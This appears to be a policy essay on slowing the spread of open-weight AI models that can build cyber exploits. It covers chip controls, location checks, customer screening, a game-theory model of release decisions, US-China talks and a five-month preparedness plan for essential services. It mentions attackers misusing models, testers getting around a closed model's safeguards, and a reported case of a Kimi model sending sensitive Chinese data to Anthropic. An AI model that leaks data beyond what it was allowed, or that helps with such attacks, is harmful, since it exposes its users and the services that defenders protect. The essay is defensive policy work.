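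Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One of the newspaper's sources said the new rule could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later, but the model was already late, partly because American developers had got better at stopping distillation. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4 instead. It has 750 billion parameters, and Z.ai says a new design lets it perform as well as models with two to three trillion. If so, better design has already made up for part of the shortage of computing power.

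### What a doubled interval is worth

Suppose only one developer publishes strong open-weight models. It releases one every six months, and each matches what closed models can do at that point. A new dangerous capability is equally likely to appear in closed models at any time between releases, so open-weight models take three months on average to match it. If the developer releases a model every twelve months instead, the average rises to six months. The adaptation buffer therefore grows by three months, half of the added interval.

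With several developers, only the earliest release counts. If n developers each publish every I months, at unrelated times, the average wait for the first release is I/(n + 1) months.

| Developers | Average wait, 6-month interval | Average wait, 12-month interval | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 2 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 7 | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 3 weeks |

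These figures assume that every developer slows down equally. If there are two developers and only Moonshot slows down, the average wait rises from 2 months to 2.5, a gain of about two weeks. So a control that reaches every capable developer is worth several times as much as one that severely restricts a single company. The gain would be larger if developers who are short of chips also published weaker models.

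If defenders fix 10 percent of their remaining exposed systems each month, extending a five-month buffer by three months cuts the share still exposed from 59 to 43 percent. Extending it by three weeks cuts the share only to about 55 percent.

Limits on computing power don't help with a model that is already public. The November rule took effect 83 days after Z.ai published GLM-5.3 and 15 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attackers who had downloaded either model needed no further training run, so the rule could not lengthen the buffer for those models' capabilities. It may still delay an open-weight model that can break into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. Without the rule, such a model seems likely between April and July 2027.

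### Smuggling and location checks

Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis say that restricted Nvidia chips that together draw more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. If each H100 and its cooling use roughly 1.4 kilowatts, that would be over a million H100s, more than the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

Public trade data make large-scale smuggling of servers into China likely, though they are a poor basis for an exact total. By value, China records importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of this gap could be innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it first sends them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But the servers that arrived through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is far too much for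 ordinary ones.

Some restricted chips are apparently for rent inside China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal for 32 servers with banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, enough for useful research but far too few to train a frontier model.

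A location check could show whether a chip has left the country where its owner registered it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within five milliseconds can be at most 500 kilometres away, and so can't be in China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip has moved, because networks are often slow.

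Location checks are the hardware measure closest to ready, because recent Nvidia data-centre chips already have the necessary keys. In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that lets owners track their chips, and the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that year, would require location checks on exported advanced chips. A smuggler could keep the chips offline or extract a key, so officials would have to inspect sites whose chips stop responding. Location checks also don't restrict who rents a chip, since one in Malaysia passes no matter who is using it.

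### Customer checks

Cloud providers can catch some of what location checks miss. A provider would verify a customer's identity, find out who owns the company and where its parent is based, and ask what the chips are for. It could then check whether the customer uses the chips that way. Thousands of chips working closely together for weeks suggest a training run, and the provider can see that pattern without looking at the customer's data.

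Banks have made similar checks for decades, so providers could start within months. Chinese buyers of H200s already have to screen their customers, including those who use the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The checks would also show officials how big the problem is. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May, notes that providers don't publish how much they rent to China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government needs customer checks to learn how China uses computing power and gets around the existing rules.

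Shell companies and resellers are the main weakness. A provider paid by a Singapore company may not know that the real user is in Beijing, and it has little reason to check carefully while the bills are paid. Because the November rule depends on what a supplier knows, it may reward suppliers that ask few questions. Officials should therefore test providers by sending them fake customers. Controls in one country also send customers to others. *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026) describes how Moonshot was looking for Nvidia chips at European cloud companies before the rule.

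The strength of the privacy objection depends on how small a rental triggers the checks. A provider that rents 500 chips to a company usually knows that customer already, so recording who owns the company is only slightly more intrusive. Stopping anyone from running one copy of GLM-5.3 would require providers to identify everyone who rents even a single chip, including students and hobbyists. That would involve a great deal of surveillance but add very little protection, because attackers could still buy hardware or use a stolen account.

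### Limits built into chips

Engineers could also design chips with built-in limits on their use. One design would need a signed licence that expires after a certain amount of work, so the maker could refuse to renew it for a smuggled chip. Another would let a chip communicate quickly only with a small, fixed group of others. Its owner could still run models but would find it hard to combine thousands of chips for training. A chip could also keep signed records of its work, so that its owner could prove that no training run exceeded an agreed size. Of the three features, these records would be the most useful for verifying a treaty.

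These designs are years from wide use and would not affect the millions of chips already sold. They also have to resist tampering by an owner with physical access to the chip and plenty of time. In 2021, Nvidia tried a much simpler limit that slowed gaming cards when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 a mining company had unlocked most of the others.

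A remote off switch would itself be dangerous, because someone who stole the signing keys could shut down chips in hospitals and banks as well as smuggled ones. Buyers abroad may also refuse chips that another government can disable. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Signed records and location checks carry less of this risk, so it makes sense to start with them.

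### Chinese chips and lost sales

Critics argue that controls push China to build its own chips. DeepSeek said in December that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for one of its models. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). Each is about half as fast as an H100, so the new site would be about as powerful as Horinger. It would also use half of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

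Chinese chips are better suited to running models than to training them. How fast a model runs often depends on how fast the chip can read its memory, and Epoch AI thinks the Chinese 950DT may match Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar, though the B300 does over three times as many calculations per dollar. Training on Chinese chips has begun, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese chips is unstable. It expects them to train on Chinese chips when they have to, at extra cost.

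Substitutes won't let China catch up in total computing power soon. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory. But proliferation only requires matching last year's frontier model, and substitutes may be enough for that.

SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The true loss is smaller, because data centres can sell the computing power to other customers. Asian operators are already approaching American customers, and the rental price of a B300 fell 7 percent in November. Cheaper rentals help honest users and also any criminal who needs only one chip.

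Delaying hacking ability by a few weeks or months would probably not justify losing several billion dollars. Chip controls have to be justified mainly by the wider rivalry with China, including its military use of AI. A government that already has the controls for those reasons can count the extra time for defenders as a benefit, but it should not rely on more than a few weeks when planning its defences until the 2027 releases show how much delay the rule has caused.

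## Changing incentives and reaching agreements between rivals

Chip controls can slow a rival that doesn't want to cooperate. An agreement needs less policing than chip controls do, but only if each side gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Most developers and governments currently gain more by spreading AI than by holding it back.

### Why actors publish

Releasing a model's weights for free attracts users quickly. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies choose Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best closed ones. It calls open release a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. Developers also publish weights for their own reasons: it attracts engineers who want others to use their work, and it lets a company that is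 short of chips have others run its model.

Governments, meanwhile, want models that no foreign supplier can switch off. The committee compares Chinese models to the cheap Huawei network equipment that small American carriers bought and that Congress later had to pay to remove. Its first group of recommendations covers building an American alternative. If that means more American open-weight models, each country will be responding to the other's releases with more of its own.

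If only one developer withholds a capability, it loses users and the capability still becomes available before long. DeepSeek's new policy, published on 3 December, reflects this. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will approve hosted use and the release of weights separately, and will compare each model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed models. This comparison is sensible for a single company, but if every developer relies on it, each release makes the next one easier to justify.

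### The decision as a game

Suppose two countries, A and B, each have a developer with an equally dangerous model. Each government decides whether its developer publishes now or waits five months. If both wait, defenders can prevent $80 million in losses from attacks, $40 million in each country. If only one developer publishes now, it takes $60 million of business from the other. The table shows the results in millions of dollars, with country A's first.

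| | B waits | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0, 0 | −100, +20 |
| A publishes | +20, −100 | −40, −40 |

A is better off publishing whether or not B does, and the same is true for B. So both publish and each loses $40 million, although neither would have lost anything if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Publishing always brings in $60 million more business than waiting. It adds harm only if the other country would have waited, because otherwise attackers get a model anyway. Let g be the extra business, h the harm to a country from attacks, and p the chance that the other side waits. A country should then wait if p × h is greater than g, or

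p > g/h.

Here g/h is 60/40, which is more than 1, so no amount of trust is enough. Four changes could bring it below 1:

| Change | New value | Trust needed (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Shared warning | h = 90 | 67% |
| Reciprocal delay | g = 12 | 30% |
| Secure access worth $25 million | g = 35 | 88% |
| Penalty of $50 million | g = 10 | 25% |

A shared warning works if joint tests convince both governments that attacks would cost each of them $90 million. Under reciprocal delay, each side promises to wait as long as the other does, and to publish within a month if the other breaks the promise. A country that breaks it is then ahead for only one month instead of five, so it gains a fifth as much. Under an offer of secure access, a country that waits can use the other's best closed model to defend its hospitals and banks, but loses that access if it publishes. A penalty above $60 million would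 make waiting the better choice even for a country that expected the other to publish.

The game assumes that whoever decides also bears the harm. A company bears very little of it, so its h is close to zero and only a smaller gain or a penalty will change its decision. With more than two developers, p is the chance that none of the others publishes. If there are six others and each is 90 percent likely to wait, p is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. In this example, that is high enough for reciprocal delay but not for a shared warning alone.

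### What the United States and China have in common

Terrorists and criminals could attack power grids and banks in either country. Chan points out that if only one country's models refuse to help, attackers will use the other's. He proposes common safety guidelines, exchanges of information about people who try to misuse AI, and a hotline. The hotline would matter if a group made its attack look like the work of the other government. Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the same collection, adds that such cooperation wouldn't require either country to limit its own AI development. That makes it easier to agree on, but it avoids the hardest question, which is what to do about open models that Chinese industry depends on and criminals can download.

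Official talks have so far produced channels for communication but few commitments. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards trade, according to MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Two years later, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder (2026), in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

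In September, the United States proposed that it and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) confirms that officials discussed AI that month as part of their trade talks. Days later, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

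When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. None of these commitments limits what a developer may publish.

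There are some signs that the Chinese government has become more worried about its own open models. Bessent said that Chinese officials "didn't realize how powerful their open source models are", and mentioned an incident in which a Kimi model sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic (Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). Bessent was describing the other side in a negotiation, so his account is weak evidence, but DeepSeek's new policy supports the same conclusion.

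Chinese rules do not yet adequately address that worry. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards bodies issued in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it is only guidance. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls in general terms for monitoring AI risks. In 2026 China's highest court advised that a provider of AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). The official commentary adds that developers of more autonomous systems must take more care. A developer that tested its model properly before publishing it would probably owe nothing, so the court's approach adds little to the penalty in the game.

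Specialists disagree about how much the talks should attempt. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander want experts to exchange testing methods and safeguards, and want to keep chip controls and limits on open models out of the talks. They think China would see pressure over open models as an attempt to make it less competitive.

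They are probably right about the first meetings. But if the talks never cover open weights, they will leave out the main way that hacking ability spread in 2026. Joint tests of open models would be a good start, because they could raise each government's estimate of h without asking China to give anything up. An offer of secure access is much less likely. No Chinese institution was in Project Glasswing, and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos.

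### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival powers will restrain each other, by force if necessary. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, its rivals can first spy on the project and then secretly corrupt its training. Training runs are unpredictable, so the owner might mistake the damage for an ordinary fault. If secret sabotage fails, the rivals can launch open cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre.

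The owner of an AI data centre can't easily protect it from rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long and that the project's total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. A state that expects its rivals to wreck its AI project has little reason to start. To keep the standoff stable, the researchers want states to make clear which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services.

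Such threats work only against an owner who has a lot to lose and a large target at a known address. A criminal group running GLM-5.3 on one rented chip has neither, and destroying that chip would leave every other copy intact. A threat to bomb Z.ai's data centres to stop it from publishing would not be believable either, because Z.ai was matching an ability that American companies already had, not seeking dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise the limits of deterrence, so they have a separate nonproliferation plan for terrorists.

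The two plans can also conflict. Their list of possible hostile acts includes stealing a rival's model weights. A state that stole them would create another copy of a dangerous model, which someone could then leak.

### What an agreement could cover

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states would keep a voluntary promise to halt dangerous AI development. Armed forces want hacking ability, and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. This objection is much weaker for an agreement not to publish certain model weights, because each government could keep the hacking ability for itself.

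A promise not to publish is also the easiest to check:

| Commitment | How others could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Don't publish models above an agreed danger level | Test the models that appear online | The copies are already out |
| Protect unpublished weights | Inspections, practice attacks | Inspectors may learn secrets |
| Limit large training runs | Chip records, visits to data centres | Smaller runs become more capable |
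| Stop certain research | Informants, auditors, code reviews | Researchers need few chips |
| Report serious incidents | Compare reports with intelligence | A state can hide what nobody else has seen |

Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to limiting open releases, tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. They give their lowest readiness rating to hardware that tracks its own location and to models that nobody can retrain for dangerous uses. Governments could therefore begin with paper records and site visits, and add chip-based checks later.

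Research is harder to monitor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of two leading open-weight models, which found that about half of the innovations behind them had required less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But confirming that an idea works at full scale takes far more chips, so inspectors would have a better chance of noticing the research then.

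People may be easier to track than chips, because only tens of thousands of researchers matter for frontier AI, by Scher's estimate. He lists 28 measures and puts informants first among those for finding secret projects. An agreement could include payments to informants, like those from the American securities regulator, which gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. States could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could also check a company's code and report only violations, which would protect its other secrets.

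Scher speculates that making such research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. But AI systems may soon do much of the research, and they are easier to copy and harder to find than people. Scher designed these measures to prevent superintelligence. Watching thousands of researchers this closely would be disproportionate if the only aim were to delay hacking tools by a few months.

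### What carries over from arms control

| | What is scarce | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Enriched uranium, plutonium | Enrichment plants, reactors, test explosions |
| Biological weapons | Mostly skill | Very little, since the laboratories look ordinary |
| Training a frontier model | Advanced chips | Large data centres |
| Using published weights | Almost nothing | The release, but not who uses the model |

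Nuclear inspection is a fairly good model for monitoring large training runs because chips are scarce and big data centres are visible. Treaties from SALT I to New START also barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar means of checking compliance, and an AI agreement could copy that rule.

Published weights are more like biological weapons. Michael O'Hanlon, also writing in Chan's collection, notes that laboratories and computers lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier, and that attempts to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention have failed. The Soviet Union signed that treaty in 1972 and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. A ban without checks can still establish that a weapon is unacceptable, but it won't stop a country determined to cheat.

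Even strong inspection rights may go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which can't refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one. An AI agreement should therefore make inspections routine, so that nobody has to accuse a rival to start one.

The nuclear system also made each government responsible for the companies and people on its own territory. Zheng warns that nuclear experience can't be applied directly to AI, because models and computing power are already spread across civilian life, often where states can't oversee them effectively. Still, this part of the system seems easier to copy than most, since China can control Z.ai and the United States can control Hugging Face far more easily than either can control the other's companies.

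### The Paris Call and the UN appeal

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The document has no deadlines and no common limits on risk, so a company could publish a dangerous model without clearly breaking its commitments. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. China's absence matters most for proliferation because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The alerts could still be useful if the signers quickly decide which incidents count as serious and whom to tell.

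Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His appeal is addressed to every country but is not binding. Trump had told the General Assembly in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China launched its own AI cooperation organisation in July with 29 countries and no major Western democracies (Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Even if countries met Guterres' deadline, the framework would arrive in November 2027, several months after an open-weight model will probably be able to break into AISI's hardest test network.

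### Which steps could come first

These steps are in rough order of how fast governments or companies could agree on them:

1. **Notice before a release (days).** A developer can announce a date and warn software makers about the flaws its model has found, without waiting for rivals to sign anything. If the weights appear without notice, everyone can see that the promise has failed.
2. **A working incident channel (weeks).** The United States and China have already agreed to have one. They still need contacts who answer at any hour and a list of incidents to report. If officials learn of a serious incident from the news, the channel isn't working.
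3. **Shared tests and information about attackers (months).** Each side could begin with cases that reveal little about its own intelligence methods. Vague or late reports would be a sign that it is holding back.
4. **Reciprocal delay for models that build exploits (six months to a year).** Developers would need a common test and a fixed waiting period, and at least seven Chinese companies would have to take part. One unannounced release could end the arrangement.
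5. **A ban on publishing models that give novices practical help with pathogens (about a year).** Both countries would be victims of a pandemic, and neither would have to give up military hacking tools. The hard part is agreeing on a test that doesn't itself spread dangerous knowledge.
6. **Inspected limits on training and research (several years).** These require the most trust, new technology, and probably laws in each country.

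Governments should start negotiating the biological ban now, even though other steps would be quicker, because defences against a new pathogen take years to build.

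## Organising a preparation effort in weeks or months

Suppose an official learns that in about five months anyone will be able to download a model with a dangerous new hacking ability. Treaties and chip controls won't change that date much, but five months is enough time to put someone in charge, choose which threats to prepare for, find out which services would fail first, fund whatever can be ready in time, rehearse, and review progress every month.

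The expected date could also be wrong. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist and Khan expected Chinese organisations to be able to deploy a model like Mythos widely by the end of 2026, which they thought gave the United States around four months. But GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits by late August. The official should therefore do the most useful work first, so the effort still helps if the capability arrives in half the expected time.

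### Putting someone in charge

The lead should be one named person who can spend money, borrow staff from other agencies and order a public service to switch to its fallback procedures. A deputy needs the same powers, since attacks often come at night or on holidays.

Fist and Khan propose a division of work for the American government. The Commerce Department would lead on frontier AI, with CAISI as the centre for testing. The CDC, the health agency, would manage biological risks, the NSA and CISA would handle cybersecurity, and the Treasury would handle financial risks. This establishes who gives expert advice, but not who makes decisions when an attack on a power company also closes hospitals and stops card payments. The lead's written appointment should specify who makes decisions in such cases.

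### Choosing scenarios and finding weak points

Two or three scenarios are enough. Each should name the attacker, the target, the first harm and the number of people affected. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) warns against inferring future risks only from past experience. It proposes writing and refining catastrophe scenarios systematically, then estimating how likely and how costly each one is. Insurance offers a precedent, since the American government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, wants the government to do the same for the most severe AI risks.

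Estimates of how likely each event is and how much it would cost will be rough guesses, but they help with comparisons. A 2 percent chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $20 million. A 30 percent chance of losing $50 million is an expected loss of $15 million, so the less likely event deserves at least as much attention.

Next, the lead needs a list of what would fail first. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another and have little slack. For example, after the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update in 2024, airlines stopped flights, hospitals cancelled surgeries and banks stopped processing transactions, at a cost of over $5 billion according to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. No attacker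 was involved, and the organisations affected had little in common except a supplier. The lead should therefore list the suppliers that many services share and ask each service how long it could run without them.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues call their three kinds of adaptation avoidance (making a harmful use harder to attempt), defence (making it less likely to succeed) and remedy (limiting the damage). Suppose an extremist group uses a downloaded model to break into a regional power company and cuts off 400,000 people in winter. The lead's plan might look like this:

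| | Measures | What to check each month |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | Take control systems off the public internet; agree with foreign police on how to trace and prosecute attackers | How many control systems an outside scan can reach |
| Defend | Repair software; share signs of break-ins among power companies | How long staff take to notice a practice break-in |
| Remedy | Train crews to switch power by hand; secure backup power for hospitals; plan compensation | How long crews take to restore power in a drill |

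Bernardi and colleagues also describe a three-step cycle: assess the risks, assess possible responses, then carry out the best ones and measure whether they work. In this scenario, a drill might show that crews need 14 hours to restore power, but one hospital has generator fuel for only 10. The lead then compares responses. More fuel costs $40,000 and takes a week. Training the crews costs $300,000 and takes two months, but would help everyone. The lead buys the fuel immediately and starts the training too. If crews still need 12 hours in the next drill, the training isn't working well enough and the lead should change it.

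### Triggers

The lead should decide in advance which events will set off which actions. Otherwise people will spend the first days after a warning arguing about whether it is serious.

| Trigger | Time left in 2026 | What starts |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model passes a set test | 143 days, from Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3 | All work that takes more than a month |
| A developer announces an open release | 14 days for GLM-5.3, 11 for Kimi K3 | Extra shifts, backup checks, warnings to essential services |
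| An authority confirms a serious incident | None | Fallback procedures wherever the same attack could work |

The test has to be specific. One possible standard is three complete attacks in ten attempts on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network. Mythos Preview met that standard in April, but Kimi K3 did not in July, with one success in ten. The lead should also name the person who checks the results, and get advance approval for the spending that each trigger releases, because a trigger that leads only to a meeting saves no time.

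The triggers may not come in this order. A developer might publish a model with no notice, or criminals might misuse a closed model before an open one matches it. Each trigger should therefore work on its own.

### What incident-reporting laws supply

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both laws also require developers to publish their safety frameworks, and California protects whistleblowers. Officials can learn from the frameworks which abilities a developer considers dangerous, and from the incident reports when something has already gone wrong.

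Fifteen days is a long time to wait for an incident report. If an incident had occurred on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a report filed on the last permitted day would have arrived after the weights were public. New York's shorter deadline is much more useful.

Neither deadline helps when there is no incident to report. A model that passes a hacking test hasn't harmed anyone yet, and the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what people do with downloaded copies. The victim of an attack may not know that AI was involved. Bernardi and colleagues note that AI's role in harm is often indirect and hard to trace.

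Bills in Congress would fill some of the gaps. Fist and Khan describe the FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report incidents within 72 hours and disclose whether they were using the model involved internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover some unreleased models that can greatly speed up AI research. Covering these models could give officials earlier warning, because developers often have a model months before they release it.

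Without waiting for Congress, the lead can ask hospitals, banks and utilities to agree to call one telephone number within a day to report any serious break-in, whether or not they suspect AI. The lead would learn more from several similar reports in a week than from a confirmed account of one attack a month later.

### What to start before anyone is sure

Some work has to start while the warning is still in doubt, because it takes almost as long as the time available.

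| Time needed | Measures | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Printed contact lists, a disconnected backup, generator fuel | At once |
| Two to six weeks | Tests of backups, contracts for extra staff, first rehearsals | At once, beginning with hospitals and power |
| Two to four months | Training for manual operation, paper procedures, spare equipment | At once, even if the warning may be false |
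| More than five months | Large spare transformers, new control systems | On a separate budget, with a stopgap for this year |

A numerical example illustrates the case for starting early. Suppose a measure takes three months, costs $2 million and saves $10 million if it is ready when the capability spreads. The official thinks the warning has a 30 percent chance of being false. If the warning is true, the capability has a 10 percent chance of spreading within three months and a 50 percent chance of spreading within five months.

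Starting now gives a 90 percent chance of finishing in time if the warning is true. The expected saving is 0.7 × 0.9 × $10 million, or $6.3 million, which leaves a net benefit of $4.3 million after the $2 million cost. If the official instead waited two months to learn for certain whether the warning was true, they would avoid spending money on a false alarm but have only a 50 percent chance of finishing in time. The expected net benefit would then be $2.1 million. With these figures, the official should start now unless the chance of a false alarm is above two thirds.

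Many of these measures are useful even if the warning is wrong. Offline backups help after a fire, and crews who can switch power by hand help after a storm. Fist and Khan use a similar standard for their own proposals, which should cost little or bring clear benefits even if the risk they address never materialises.

### The first week to the fifth month

In the first week, the government names the lead and approves an emergency budget. The lead writes a page on each scenario and sets the triggers. Every essential service disconnects one recent backup from its network and gives the lead a contact who will answer at night.

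By day 30, the lead has the list of shared suppliers and has signed contracts for extra staff. Hospitals and utilities have tried to restore at least one important system from a backup. At the first monthly review, the lead should stop paying for any project that can't finish in time, unless it has its own long-term budget, and move the money to projects that can.

By day 90, each essential service should have run for at least one full shift without its main computer systems. Some of these rehearsals should be unannounced, because staff who know the date will prepare in ways they couldn't before a real attack. Households should have received advice on supplies. The lead should also have checked what would happen if the release came the next day, because it might come that soon.

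In the fifth month, the lead runs one exercise in which power, payments and telephones fail together. Services put extra staff on call and postpone risky, non-urgent system changes until after the expected release. The reviews continue afterwards, because attackers will still have the model and may take months to plan a serious attack.

### Keeping essential services running

Manual operation works only if enough people still know how to do it. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews restored it within hours, largely by going to substations and switching equipment by hand. A company that has automated its substations and let its experienced staff retire may need months to train replacements.

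Backups have to be offline because an attacker who controls a network can often delete every copy connected to it. Restoring 50 terabytes from a backup at one gigabit per second takes more than four and a half days, so a hospital should decide beforehand which systems it needs first. Allergy records and drug doses probably come before billing. Until the computers work again, staff need paper charts, recent printouts for current patients and an agreement with nearby hospitals on where ambulances will go.

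Shops can keep some cash and set card terminals to accept small purchases while offline. A benefits agency can arrange for banks to repeat last month's payments if it can't calculate new ones. Some people would receive the wrong amount, but that is much easier to fix than millions of people receiving nothing.

Emergency services need a tested way to communicate, such as radios, that doesn't depend on their usual telephone and internet companies. The government should tell the public early where genuine announcements will appear, including on broadcast radio, because scammers may use the confusion to send false ones. The first announcement can cover which services have stopped, what to do and when to expect more news, without explaining the cause.

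Jackson argues that individuals, companies and local governments can all contribute to resilience, as they did in civil defence. The European Commission's 2025 preparedness strategy encourages households to keep supplies for at least 72 hours. That means water, food, medicines, a torch, a battery radio and some cash. Officials should give this advice months ahead so that people can buy a little at a time. If they wait until an attack, shops will run out, and the people with the least money will be the least prepared.

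The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026 were an unplanned test of such fallbacks. They affected Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, as the Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026). A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack.

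An official can still learn from these outages. Grounding aircraft keeps passengers safe but strands them, so an airport also needs a plan for looking after them. An office that keeps its emergency plan in Microsoft 365 may be unable to open it when that service fails. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws found by AI, so every urgent repair should come with a way to undo it. The cause of an outage is often unclear for hours, so staff should switch to fallbacks when a service stops, without waiting to learn whether it was attacked.

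### Checking the plan against a pre-mortem

In a pre-mortem, planners imagine that a disaster has already happened and work out which decisions led to it. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper and three co-authors, applies this method to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. The paper, published by the Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, examines mistakes by developers, model distributors and governments. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may occur.

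For each of the nine predictions, the lead can ask who would notice the attack first and which part of the plan would help if the prediction came true. If there is no answer, the plan has a gap. Because the predictions are falsifiable, the lead can also compare them with real incidents at each monthly review and revise the scenarios when a prediction turns out to be wrong.

Two expectations Casper gave in an interview with the Harvard Gazette (Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*) point to gaps in the plan so far. Governments and developers worry mainly about biological, chemical and cyber attacks, but the power company scenario covers only one of these. The lead should at least ask fire services and hospitals how they would handle a chemical release. Casper also expects a very large attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded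 closed one. Triggers only for open releases would miss the closed model, so the lead should add one for when outside testers find a reliable way around the safeguards of a closed model that has passed the set test.

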